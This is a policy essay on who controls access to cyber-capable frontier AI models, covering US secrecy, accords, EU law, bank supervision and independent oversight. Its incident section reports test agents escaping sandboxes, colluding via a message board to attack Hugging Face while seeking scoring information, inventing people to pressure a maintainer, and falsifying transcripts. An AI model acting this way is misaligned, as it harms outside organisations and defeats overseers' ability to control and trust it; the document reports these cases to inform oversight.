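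*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy helps the large companies that have read the rules. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some smaller companies attended the August meeting, but open-source developers were largely absent. A laboratory that wasn't there can't plan a release around a 30-day review if it doesn't know whether its model would be covered. Similarly, hospitals and software maintainers don't know how to become trusted partners.

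In September a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. The White House had not done so by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. Conner also asked whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

### The September accord and the December deadlines

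On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The accord followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached beyond their test environments.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

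None of the four layers concerns who may use a model. The accord could still make restricted access safer, since an auditor might discover that a company's monitoring fails to detect stolen accounts. But the accord doesn't help a hospital get access to a model or show how the government chooses trusted partners.

The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a turn away from the scrutiny that the June order had promised. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), written before the accord, described the June order as a turn towards caution. Both descriptions fit the policy at the time, and this shift is part of why the next step is hard to predict.

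On 3 December, officials met the companies again, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

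These dates make it easier to check whether a company is keeping to the accord, for example by having an auditor on 1 January. They are less useful for judging the quality of the audits. Each company hires its own auditor, and four weeks is very little time to find one who understands cyber-capable models. The companies have promised to meet the dates, but the law does not require them to.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who have 120 days, until about the start of February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

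### Does the government need this much secrecy?

The administration has good reasons for some of this secrecy. A published set of cyber tests could show foreign governments which attacks the NSA thinks are possible, and companies could train their models to score just under the threshold. The list of trusted partners is also sensitive, because thieves who saw it would know whose accounts to steal.

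These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework. The Next Web reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. The White House could therefore publish its rules without revealing the tests. It could also explain how an organisation qualifies as a partner without naming the partners. Anthropic does roughly this for its own access tiers. A policy memo on the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* page recommends publishing such criteria and having the models independently assessed.

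People who otherwise disagree about regulation have criticized the secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn the criteria, the companies covered or the reasons for any decision. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to rules that are both secret and voluntary.

In June the White House also told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026). CAISI has since published assessments of Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so the restriction seems to apply mainly to American ones. If so, outsiders can read the government's evaluations of models that attackers can download, but not of the restricted models they need for comparison.

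Speed is a better reason to make the framework voluntary than to keep it secret, since publishing a finished document takes little time. Agencies finished the framework in two months, and Congress would probably have taken much longer to pass a law. The same flexibility helped Lutnick reverse his own order in 18 days.

The administration also wanted to avoid a licensing system, which could slow every release and favour companies with large legal departments. Under a licensing law, companies would at least know the requirements, get an answer by a deadline and be able to appeal. Under the present arrangement, a company can decline the review, but it knows that Commerce once imposed an export ban in response to a refusal to pause. During the dispute, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process, set out in law and based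 on technical facts.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Vague rules are more worrying when the people applying them are already in a dispute with one of the companies. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful" military purposes (Opinio Juris, *(Ir-)Responsible by Design*, 2026). Anthropic wanted to keep some limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned about mass surveillance of Americans and about weapons that choose whom to kill on their own (CNAS, *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare*, 2026). A $200 million contract was at stake. After the talks broke down, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and began looking for other suppliers, Fortune (2026) reports.

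The director of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, decides which models are covered. So the department that calls Anthropic a risk also has the main say over whether the government treats Anthropic's models as dangerous. It could use that power to delay a model, or to keep it from particular partners, until Anthropic made concessions on military uses.

There is no public evidence that this has happened. The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, sent the June letter, after a report from Amazon. Two weeks later, OpenAI also had to limit its new model, although it had no such quarrel over the release.

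The government made a request of OpenAI but threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties. GPT-5.5 also stayed on sale throughout, although it could find the same flaws as Fable. The government may have treated the companies differently because Anthropic did not pause its release when officials asked. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether another company would have been treated the same way.

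Congress may soon be able to find out more. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January they can subpoena the framework and hear about the classified tests in closed session. Replacing the framework with a law would be harder, because Trump could veto a bill and the Democrats, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

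## What can countries outside the United States do?

Unlike Congress, other countries' parliaments can't subpoena the rules on who may use American models, even though a flaw in Windows endangers a hospital in Lisbon as much as one in Boston. Most of the leading cyber-capable models are American, and nearly all the others are Chinese. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI.

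### Who got access, and when

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with mostly American members. According to Bocconi University's *AI’s Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, AISI could test Mythos Preview but British banks couldn't use it, and Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey complained about this.

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises both the local subsidiaries of JPMorganChase, a Glasswing member, and European banks that had no access. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, called this "unfortunate" in The Irish Times' *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws* (2026). He could only hope that the American banks would tell their competitors what they had learned.

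Japan's three largest banks asked the US government for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Their officials met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on 12 May, and the American side said it would consider the request favourably, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The next day, a source expected the banks to have access in about two weeks, according to CNA's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks*. No export control applied to Mythos yet, but the US government already influenced who got it. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* cites reports that the administration was resisting Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations access.

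Anthropic expanded the programme in June to organisations in more than 15 countries. The organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. But euro zone banks still had no access on 7 July.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, spent weeks in the spring trying to get Mythos and failed, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission its own cyber model, as LaCasse describes in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. At the end of May, Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides then had to settle the terms, including how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems while European officials used its model, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The US export controls complicated those talks.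 ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

| Who | What they got | When (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Mythos Preview, for testing | April |
| Japan's three largest banks | Mythos (expected) | Late May |
| About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries | Mythos Preview, after security checks | From June |
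| Euro zone banks | No access to Mythos | As of 7 July |
| ENISA (EU) | Mythos 5, but not 5.1 | September |

Anthropic has given ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, and ENISA also has OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Mythos 5 is still stronger than GLM-5.3, which anyone could download by September. But ENISA advises and coordinates, so its access doesn't let a German bank scan its own code.

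### What a testing agreement is worth

Britain chose to make itself useful to the AI companies. Under voluntary agreements, the companies give AISI their models before release, and AISI tells them what the models can do and how well the safeguards work. Few other governments could offer a test like Zero Energy in return for early access.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026) quotes the explanation in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*: "Because they're American companies". AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express reports in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that AISI wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model.

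The White House reversed its policy in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

Even a lasting agreement would solve only part of the problem. AISI can warn a British water company that attackers will soon have a dangerous new ability, but the company needs a model of its own, or a supplier with one, to look for flaws in its control software.

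### Asking for guarantees

Woodward and Rogoyski, who want more than testing, argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national defence because attackers can get nearly equivalent models whatever the US government does. An ally that loses access therefore has to defend itself without these models against attackers who still have similar ones.

One proposal is for governments to negotiate for continued access to American AI models, as they do for energy supplies. Under such an agreement, the United States would publish its criteria for cutting off a model, consult allies before doing so, exempt their defenders and offer some remedy if it broke the agreement. American companies that withdrew a model would also keep it available to allied cybersecurity agencies, infrastructure operators and emergency responders.

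But the paper's best historical example is a reason to doubt such promises. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though it was a close ally. Russia and China also built or revived theirs, and the three together spent tens of billions of dollars. A promise about Mythos probably won't be enough either, since decades of alliance didn't make Europe trust one about GPS.

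A weaker promise, such as 30 days' notice, could still be valuable. Users had no warning in June. With that notice, a power company halfway through checking its software could finish the most urgent work and move the rest to another model.

Access may also require political concessions. The United Arab Emirates accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a large AI partnership. A country that has less money or depends more on Chinese trade might find such terms hard to accept.

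The United States could impose controls like June's again, even though Lutnick lifted those within three weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski argued in August that governments tend to reuse powers once they have tried them. The White House's request about British testers a month later fits their prediction, though it was not a legal order.

### Could a national model close the gap?

A country could avoid this dependence by training its own frontier model, but very few can afford to. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and the largest runs should pass $1 billion by 2027. But better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance roughly every eight months.

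Suppose a leading model costs $1 billion to train today, the cost of matching it keeps halving every eight months, and the cost of training a new leading model keeps growing 3.5 times a year. In two years, a country could match today's model for about $125 million, which many countries could afford. But a new leading model would cost about $12 billion, which almost no country could afford.

A country that spent $125 million on a two-year-old model for finding flaws would get something worse than what it could download for free. The best open-weight models have recently been about four to eight months behind the restricted ones.

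Countries can build more computing capacity by sharing the cost. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a leading training cluster needs 130 to 180. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, which together would come close to the 550,000 at one American site, Colossus 2. However, Europe would still import the chips, so it would remain exposed to another kind of US export control. It would also need researchers whose skills earn very high pay at the leading companies.

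A more realistic plan is to train an existing open-weight model further on security work, much as Z.ai did to make GLM-5.3. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the cost of adapting a model to a national language in the single-digit millions of dollars. Training one to find and repair flaws could cost considerably more, since the model must practise in realistic simulated systems, but would still be far cheaper than starting from scratch. A government that did this would also have built a better attack tool, and would have to decide who may use it.

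### Keeping a model that nobody can switch off

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that important organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, with an open-weight model as a fallback. Organisations should store the fallback's parameters on their own computers or in a national data centre, because a foreign hosting service can also cut them off. They should also practise switching to it. A bank that has never run its code checks on the fallback will probably discover the problems only when it loses access to its usual model.

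Kimi K3's parameters are free, but running the model costs money. Moonshot recommends using at least 64 specialised chips. By one estimate, computing facilities for a government and its most important infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. A small country might share these facilities with its neighbours.

The strongest downloadable models are Chinese, so a country that falls back on them becomes dependent on China. China could stop its companies from releasing future models abroad, perhaps after someone used one to attack Chinese targets. Copies a country already had would keep working but fall further behind newer models each month. American policy could also interfere with access. In July, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement arguing that defenders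 need models as capable as the attackers'.

For most countries, this fallback still seems the best protection against a sudden loss of access. It costs much less than a frontier model, and GLM-5.3 has made the fallback considerably stronger since the paper was written.

### What the EU can demand of AI companies

The EU can regulate models that American companies sell in Europe. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, require a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

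The European Commission can take a model off the European market but can't make a company supply one, so these powers don't help a bank that wants access to Mythos. The Commission can also test models, but only to check compliance and risks, not to repair European software.

The first big test of these powers concerns accidents rather than access. The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Models from both companies had escaped security tests and hacked real organisations. Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had set up a simulation incorrectly and given Claude real internet access. Claude broke into three organisations with fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI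 et Anthropic*. So far the Commission has only requested information, and it received the companies' replies on 24 November.

The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers agree. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during a test, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as he said happened with Hugging Face.

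The text of the Act partly supports each side. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial outside the laboratory, which is unlike an accidental escape. Article 55 helps the Commission more, because it requires companies with the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Anthropic and OpenAI already sell such models in Europe, but they could reply that the duty applies to each model separately and hadn't begun for any model they had not yet released.

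If the Commission loses this argument, European law would have little power over the most capable models during the months when their makers know least about them. If it wins, a company might release its models later in Europe, and European defenders would wait even longer to use them.

In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) say they think EU law focuses too much on AI developers. They want more rules for the organisations that use AI agents, including limits on what an agent may do and a requirement to record its actions. They also point out that the AI Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security, where some of the most powerful hacking tools are likely to appear.

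### Making banks repair faster

A government can make companies fix the weaknesses they already know about, even without Mythos. On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote to the heads of the 110 large banks the ECB supervises directly. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) gave them until 31 October to submit a plan with named responsibilities, funding and deadlines.

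Each plan had to explain how the bank would install patches faster, detect intruders better and check that its technology suppliers were ready. Over the longer term, Buch wanted banks to replace outdated systems and practise recovering from attacks. To free up staff, she postponed an annual questionnaire about technology risks from September to February.

Elderson had explained the urgency in May, saying that an attacker might need only 30 minutes to work out the flaw behind a newly released patch, so a bank that takes weeks to install it remains exposed for a long time. He also told banks that lacking Mythos "is not an excuse for inaction".

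Other central banks were less strict than the ECB. CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* reports that Bailey said the Bank of England wouldn't be "issuing edicts" and preferred to bring banks together to share what they knew. The ECB probably needed to be firmer. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and that nearly three quarters received poor scores.

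This approach is limited because a bank can't install a patch until the supplier has written one. The ECB can tell a bank to demand faster repairs in its contracts, but the supplier may be an American company with thousands of other customers. Still, most of the attacks described so far used known weaknesses, so an ECB deadline may protect a typical bank more than an invitation to Glasswing would.

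### China's position

Chinese companies can't negotiate access to Anthropic's programmes because Anthropic bars them from all its models. Just Security predicted in May that this would make China try harder to match American models, partly by training on their answers, and give it more reason to negotiate with Washington about AI security.

Chinese companies have pursued the first option. Moonshot and Z.ai have also published their models' parameters, which makes American restrictions less effective and gives other countries an alternative to American suppliers. This gives China more influence over countries that the US government has left waiting for access.

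Keeping Chinese companies out also makes people elsewhere less safe, because homes and offices around the world use Tenda's routers and Lenovo's laptops, and the manufacturers can't use the best models to look for flaws in them. But under China's reporting rule, a Chinese company with Mythos would have to tell the government what it found, quite possibly before it had a patch.

Researchers in other countries can partly avoid this dilemma by examining Chinese products themselves and reporting any flaws they find to the manufacturer. The Chinese government would still hear about these flaws early, but so would the manufacturer, which would want them fixed.

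### International agreements

Governments have tried to control the trade in hacking tools before, and their first attempt nearly harmed the people who fix software. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology, which each country controls under its own export laws. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to the lists, roughly software that gets past a device's protections to take data or run an outsider's commands. They wanted to stop surveillance companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

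The new rules controlled the products used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. A good report of a flaw can contain that knowledge, so a researcher in Texas might have needed a licence to explain an exploit to a software maker in Germany. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences. HP withdrew that year from a contest in Tokyo where researchers demonstrated new exploits so that manufacturers could fix the flaws.

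The United States shelved its proposal and renegotiated with the other members, with Katie Moussouris among its technical advisers. In 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge that people share to get a flaw fixed or to respond to an attack. By then, defenders had spent four years dealing with a rule that was not intended for them. Any future export rule on cyber-capable models should include such exemptions from the start. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not include them.

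The Wassenaar controls would do little about today's models. They apply to products "specially designed" for intrusion software, which doesn't describe a general-purpose model like Fable, though GPT-6 Cyber comes closer. They also exempt software that anyone may freely obtain and pass on, and that exemption probably covers many open-weight models. China isn't a member, and Russia, which is, can block any change because the members decide by consensus.

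Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to address the commercial hacking market, including spyware, hackers for hire and exploit sales. The following year, more than 20 governments supported a voluntary code of practice. They promised to supervise their own use of such tools, choose suppliers carefully and regulate the companies that sell them. The code could apply to a firm that used AI to find zero-days and sold them to governments, but it was not written for a company selling a programming model that is also good at breaking into computers.

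The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is aimed at AI companies. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, they promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to warn each other about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

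The warnings may be the most useful part, since a small country could act on news of an escaped agent even without access to the model. Britain wants to go further. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Prime Minister Burnham has proposed a single set of global standards for frontier AI and plans to make it the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency. But Trump has said he will resist attempts to rein in the technology, and Britain still depends on his administration's goodwill to test American models.

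## Who should hold control: companies, governments or an independent body?

A few companies and one government decide whether a defender in Tokyo or Leeds can use the best American models. They could share that control with others, because it consists of several separate tasks: deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict, choosing who may use it, monitoring those users, hearing complaints from rejected applicants, checking the organisation in charge, and eventually ending the restriction.

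| Decision | Who makes it in the United States now | What it takes to do it well |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the danger threshold | Each company for its own models, and the NSA's director for covered frontier models | Good tests, and knowledge of how attackers work |
| Choosing users | The companies, sometimes with the government | Identity checks, and no stake in which applicant gets in |
| Monitoring users | The companies | Constant access to what users ask the model |
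| Hearing appeals | The company that refused the applicant | Speed, and no part in the first decision |
| Auditing the holder | Under the September accord, an auditor that the company hires | Full access to records, and freedom to publish bad news |
| Ending the restriction | The company, unless the government imposed it | Tests of what attackers can already download |

No single organisation is suited to all of these tasks. The people who monitor use need to work closely with the model every day, while whoever hears an appeal must have had no part in the refusal. But dividing the decisions adds delay at each handover, and each extra body learns secrets that a thief would want.

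### The case for the companies

An AI company knows its own model best and can change a user's permissions within hours. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing its past cyber tests, saw signs that a model had reached the internet, and stopped all cyber testing the same day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A government department would have had to learn of the problem before it could act. AI companies also process their customers' requests, so they are best placed to notice misuse as it happens.

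Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes giving this control to the state. His *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* argues that a nationalised AI project might be unable to employ foreigners, who make up as much as half of the researchers at the leading companies. He also thinks the risks of AI are too varied for one licensing body, which both the industry and its opponents would try to influence. He still wants some oversight of the companies, and suggests that private organisations could verify their safety claims. His objection to licensing is weaker for a body that deals only with hacking, since specialists could understand that one risk fairly well.

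The main problem with company control is that the companies sell access. Project Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. If a start-up that competes with them applied for access and Anthropic refused, the refusal might be justified, but the start-up couldn't check, because only Anthropic can compare the firms it accepted with those it refused.

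The same conflict affects when a company lifts a restriction. A company that charges a high price for a restricted model has a reason to keep the restriction even after attackers have similar capabilities. If it needs more customers, it has a reason to lift the restriction too early. The company can easily defend either choice as a judgement about safety.

### The case for governments

A government can demand evidence, prosecute an applicant who lied, and check names against police and intelligence records. It also knows things about foreign hackers that no company does. *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, April 2026) proposed that agencies and AI companies test models together against realistic attacks and share intelligence about new techniques. It also called for $500 million in matching credits to pay for AI searches of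 critical systems. The money could matter as much as the legal authority, since a water utility could pass every check and still be unable to afford the model.

Governments can also stop a model that is doing harm. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill two House members introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model capable of catastrophic harm. AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box* reports that a company could be fined up to $20 million a day if it disobeyed and would have to preserve evidence for investigators. This would be a better emergency power than the export controls the Commerce Department used in June, because Congress would have written it for such emergencies, but it wouldn't help anyone decide who should get access to a model, such as which hospital supplier.

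Giving governments control is risky because they also break into computers, and an agency that does so has a reason to keep the best tools from others. Governments can also punish critics, as the Pentagon's supply-chain label for Anthropic suggests. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex".

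Rasser still wants the government to take charge through a new security review agency created by Congress. The usual objection is that the industry would capture such an agency, but he replies that the industry can already sway the government without one. The June ban followed a report by Amazon's researchers, which Amazon's chief executive passed to the Treasury secretary, and it is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked it. This is a strong argument for having a procedure, but a less convincing one that the agency would be protected from politics, because a president could still appoint a loyal head and pressure the staff.

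In *Locked Down*, Leicht thinks governments will take control of advanced AI whatever anyone prefers, as they did with tanks and missiles. He worries that control will end up with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees", and wants security measures that give others some of the power. If he is right, it makes sense to settle who else gets a say before the next emergency, when officials will be in a hurry.

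### What happened when they tested the models

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each found that models they were testing had reached outsiders' computers. All three had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests.

OpenAI's case was the largest. Its agents were supposed to work separately on a set of hacking problems, but they found a way to leave each other messages. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI would score their answers.

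OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, a team noticed agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people who responded didn't know what the messages meant. They repaired the system and let the tests continue. Hugging Face caught the intruder on its own and reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.

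OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, which showed that its models had broken into three organisations, beginning in April. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner Irregular had left it on. One model identified its target as real and continued in all four of its runs, while a newer one stopped. A later search of 481 million transcripts found four models that had reached the internet, all in tests from the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

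AISI is a public body, and its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to put pressure on the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and it admits that it didn't reconsider this quickly enough as models improved.

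| Tester | First known action against outsiders | When the tester found out | What led to the discovery | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 July | 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network | 21 July |
| Anthropic | April | 24 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's announcement | 30 July |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about unusual traffic | 4 August |

AISI's set-up was arguably the riskiest of the three, so public control was no safer at the start. AISI did respond faster than the others, noticing the problem within about three days and stopping everything within an hour of the alert. But it was fortunate, because the alert came from general security monitoring and nobody was watching the test itself. Each place had only one incident or cluster of incidents, so this is weak evidence about whether companies or governments are more careful.

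The three incidents had some of the same causes. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in its test, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that the task was impossible without going out of bounds. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty test environments and says that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented the failures. This explanation fits Anthropic's case well but OpenAI's less well, because OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to get out.

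Anthropic also changed its explanation of its own incidents. On 30 July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the models to act as their developers intend. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to failures in operational security and to two alignment problems, including a willingness to do harm in order to complete a narrow task. Anthropic deserves credit for revising its view, but anyone who relied on the first account would have had an incomplete idea of what needed fixing.

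All three organisations published what they found, and Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had published first. A legal duty to report, which Thallam suggests Congress could create, would make this less dependent on goodwill. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the companies' voluntary reports insufficient, so it wants mandatory reports and the power to investigate serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office. Some assessments suggest that American state laws are poorly suited to such events.

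### Rules for use inside the companies

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, which OpenAI describes as an internal research model, was never meant for customers. Neither access tiers nor the US government's 30-day pre-release review would have covered it.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of AI as well as public releases (Toh, 2026, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*). Two researchers who have written papers with staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Fortune that the companies have often not deployed safeguards internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Their account is good evidence for the center's position.

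A developer's own employees are a risk too. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that researchers often work with versions that have had their safeguards removed, and that an employee could misuse one or pass it to a foreign government. Anthropic asks a small security firm to run background checks on the firm's staff before they use Mythos. The developer's employees get each model earliest and with the fewest limits, so it would be strange if they faced weaker rules.

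The danger threshold has to apply before a model's first risky use, which may be months before its release. A company could register a model with an outside body once early tests show strong hacking skills. It would then have to show who can use the model internally, who monitors that use, and whether its test environments are sealed. Researchers would have to wait to run some experiments, including ones meant to make models safer. A short list of required protections would delay them less than a separate approval for each test.

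### What an independent body would need

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it wrote that an independent organisation with public and private members "might be the ideal home" for large security projects in the medium term. It didn't offer to let that organisation decide who gets Mythos. In October, Anthropic instead expanded its own access programme and kept most of the decisions.

Several writers for Just Security, a law and policy journal, want outsiders to have a larger role. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that companies can develop and deploy AI under constraints that outsiders can verify and audit. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, argue for independent oversight because people now view advanced AI as a strategic national asset. That view also makes independence harder, since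 governments rarely let outsiders supervise their strategic assets.

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether the way Anthropic lets outsiders evaluate its models will produce meaningful oversight. The same question applies to OpenAI, and METR's investigation there shows how much access an outsider can get by invitation. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had unusually good access and saw more than a thousand complete records of what agents had thought and done. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

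However, OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine. They could not look into its later loss of control over parts of its own network, or into how it had handled the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. METR admits it knew that companies might stop inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and its candour makes them more credible. But an investigator with a legal right to enter would not have had to consider that risk.

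According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents that would have deep access and could last months. The logs also need checking, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. An auditor who reads only what the company supplies could therefore miss something.

Anthropic now also sets conditions for the people who test its models. After the incidents, it paused outside cyber tests and asked testers to seal their environments, state the limits clearly and monitor each run live. These precautions are sensible, and AISI's incident shows why outside testers need them. But they also let Anthropic stop an outside test for safety reasons that only Anthropic has assessed. It would be better for an independent body to write the conditions and apply them to both companies and testers.

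Companies can also gain influence through money. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress, would license independent verification organisations to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) welcomes the market for oversight this would create. A market could attract experts faster than a government could hire them. But if companies choose their own verifiers, they may choose lenient ones, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the verifiers and paying them from a levy on all the companies.

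*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) compares three ways of assigning models to access tiers. Developers are fast but nobody checks them, and regulators have authority but are slow and use crude thresholds. The paper recommends independent evaluators such as the national AI safety institutes, with an international standards body modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. The institutes have the expertise. But AISI is independent only of the companies, since it is part of the British government and the White House was able to interrupt its early access in September. The IETF works in public and its standards are voluntary, so it offers little guidance on handling secret tests or a company that refuses to comply.

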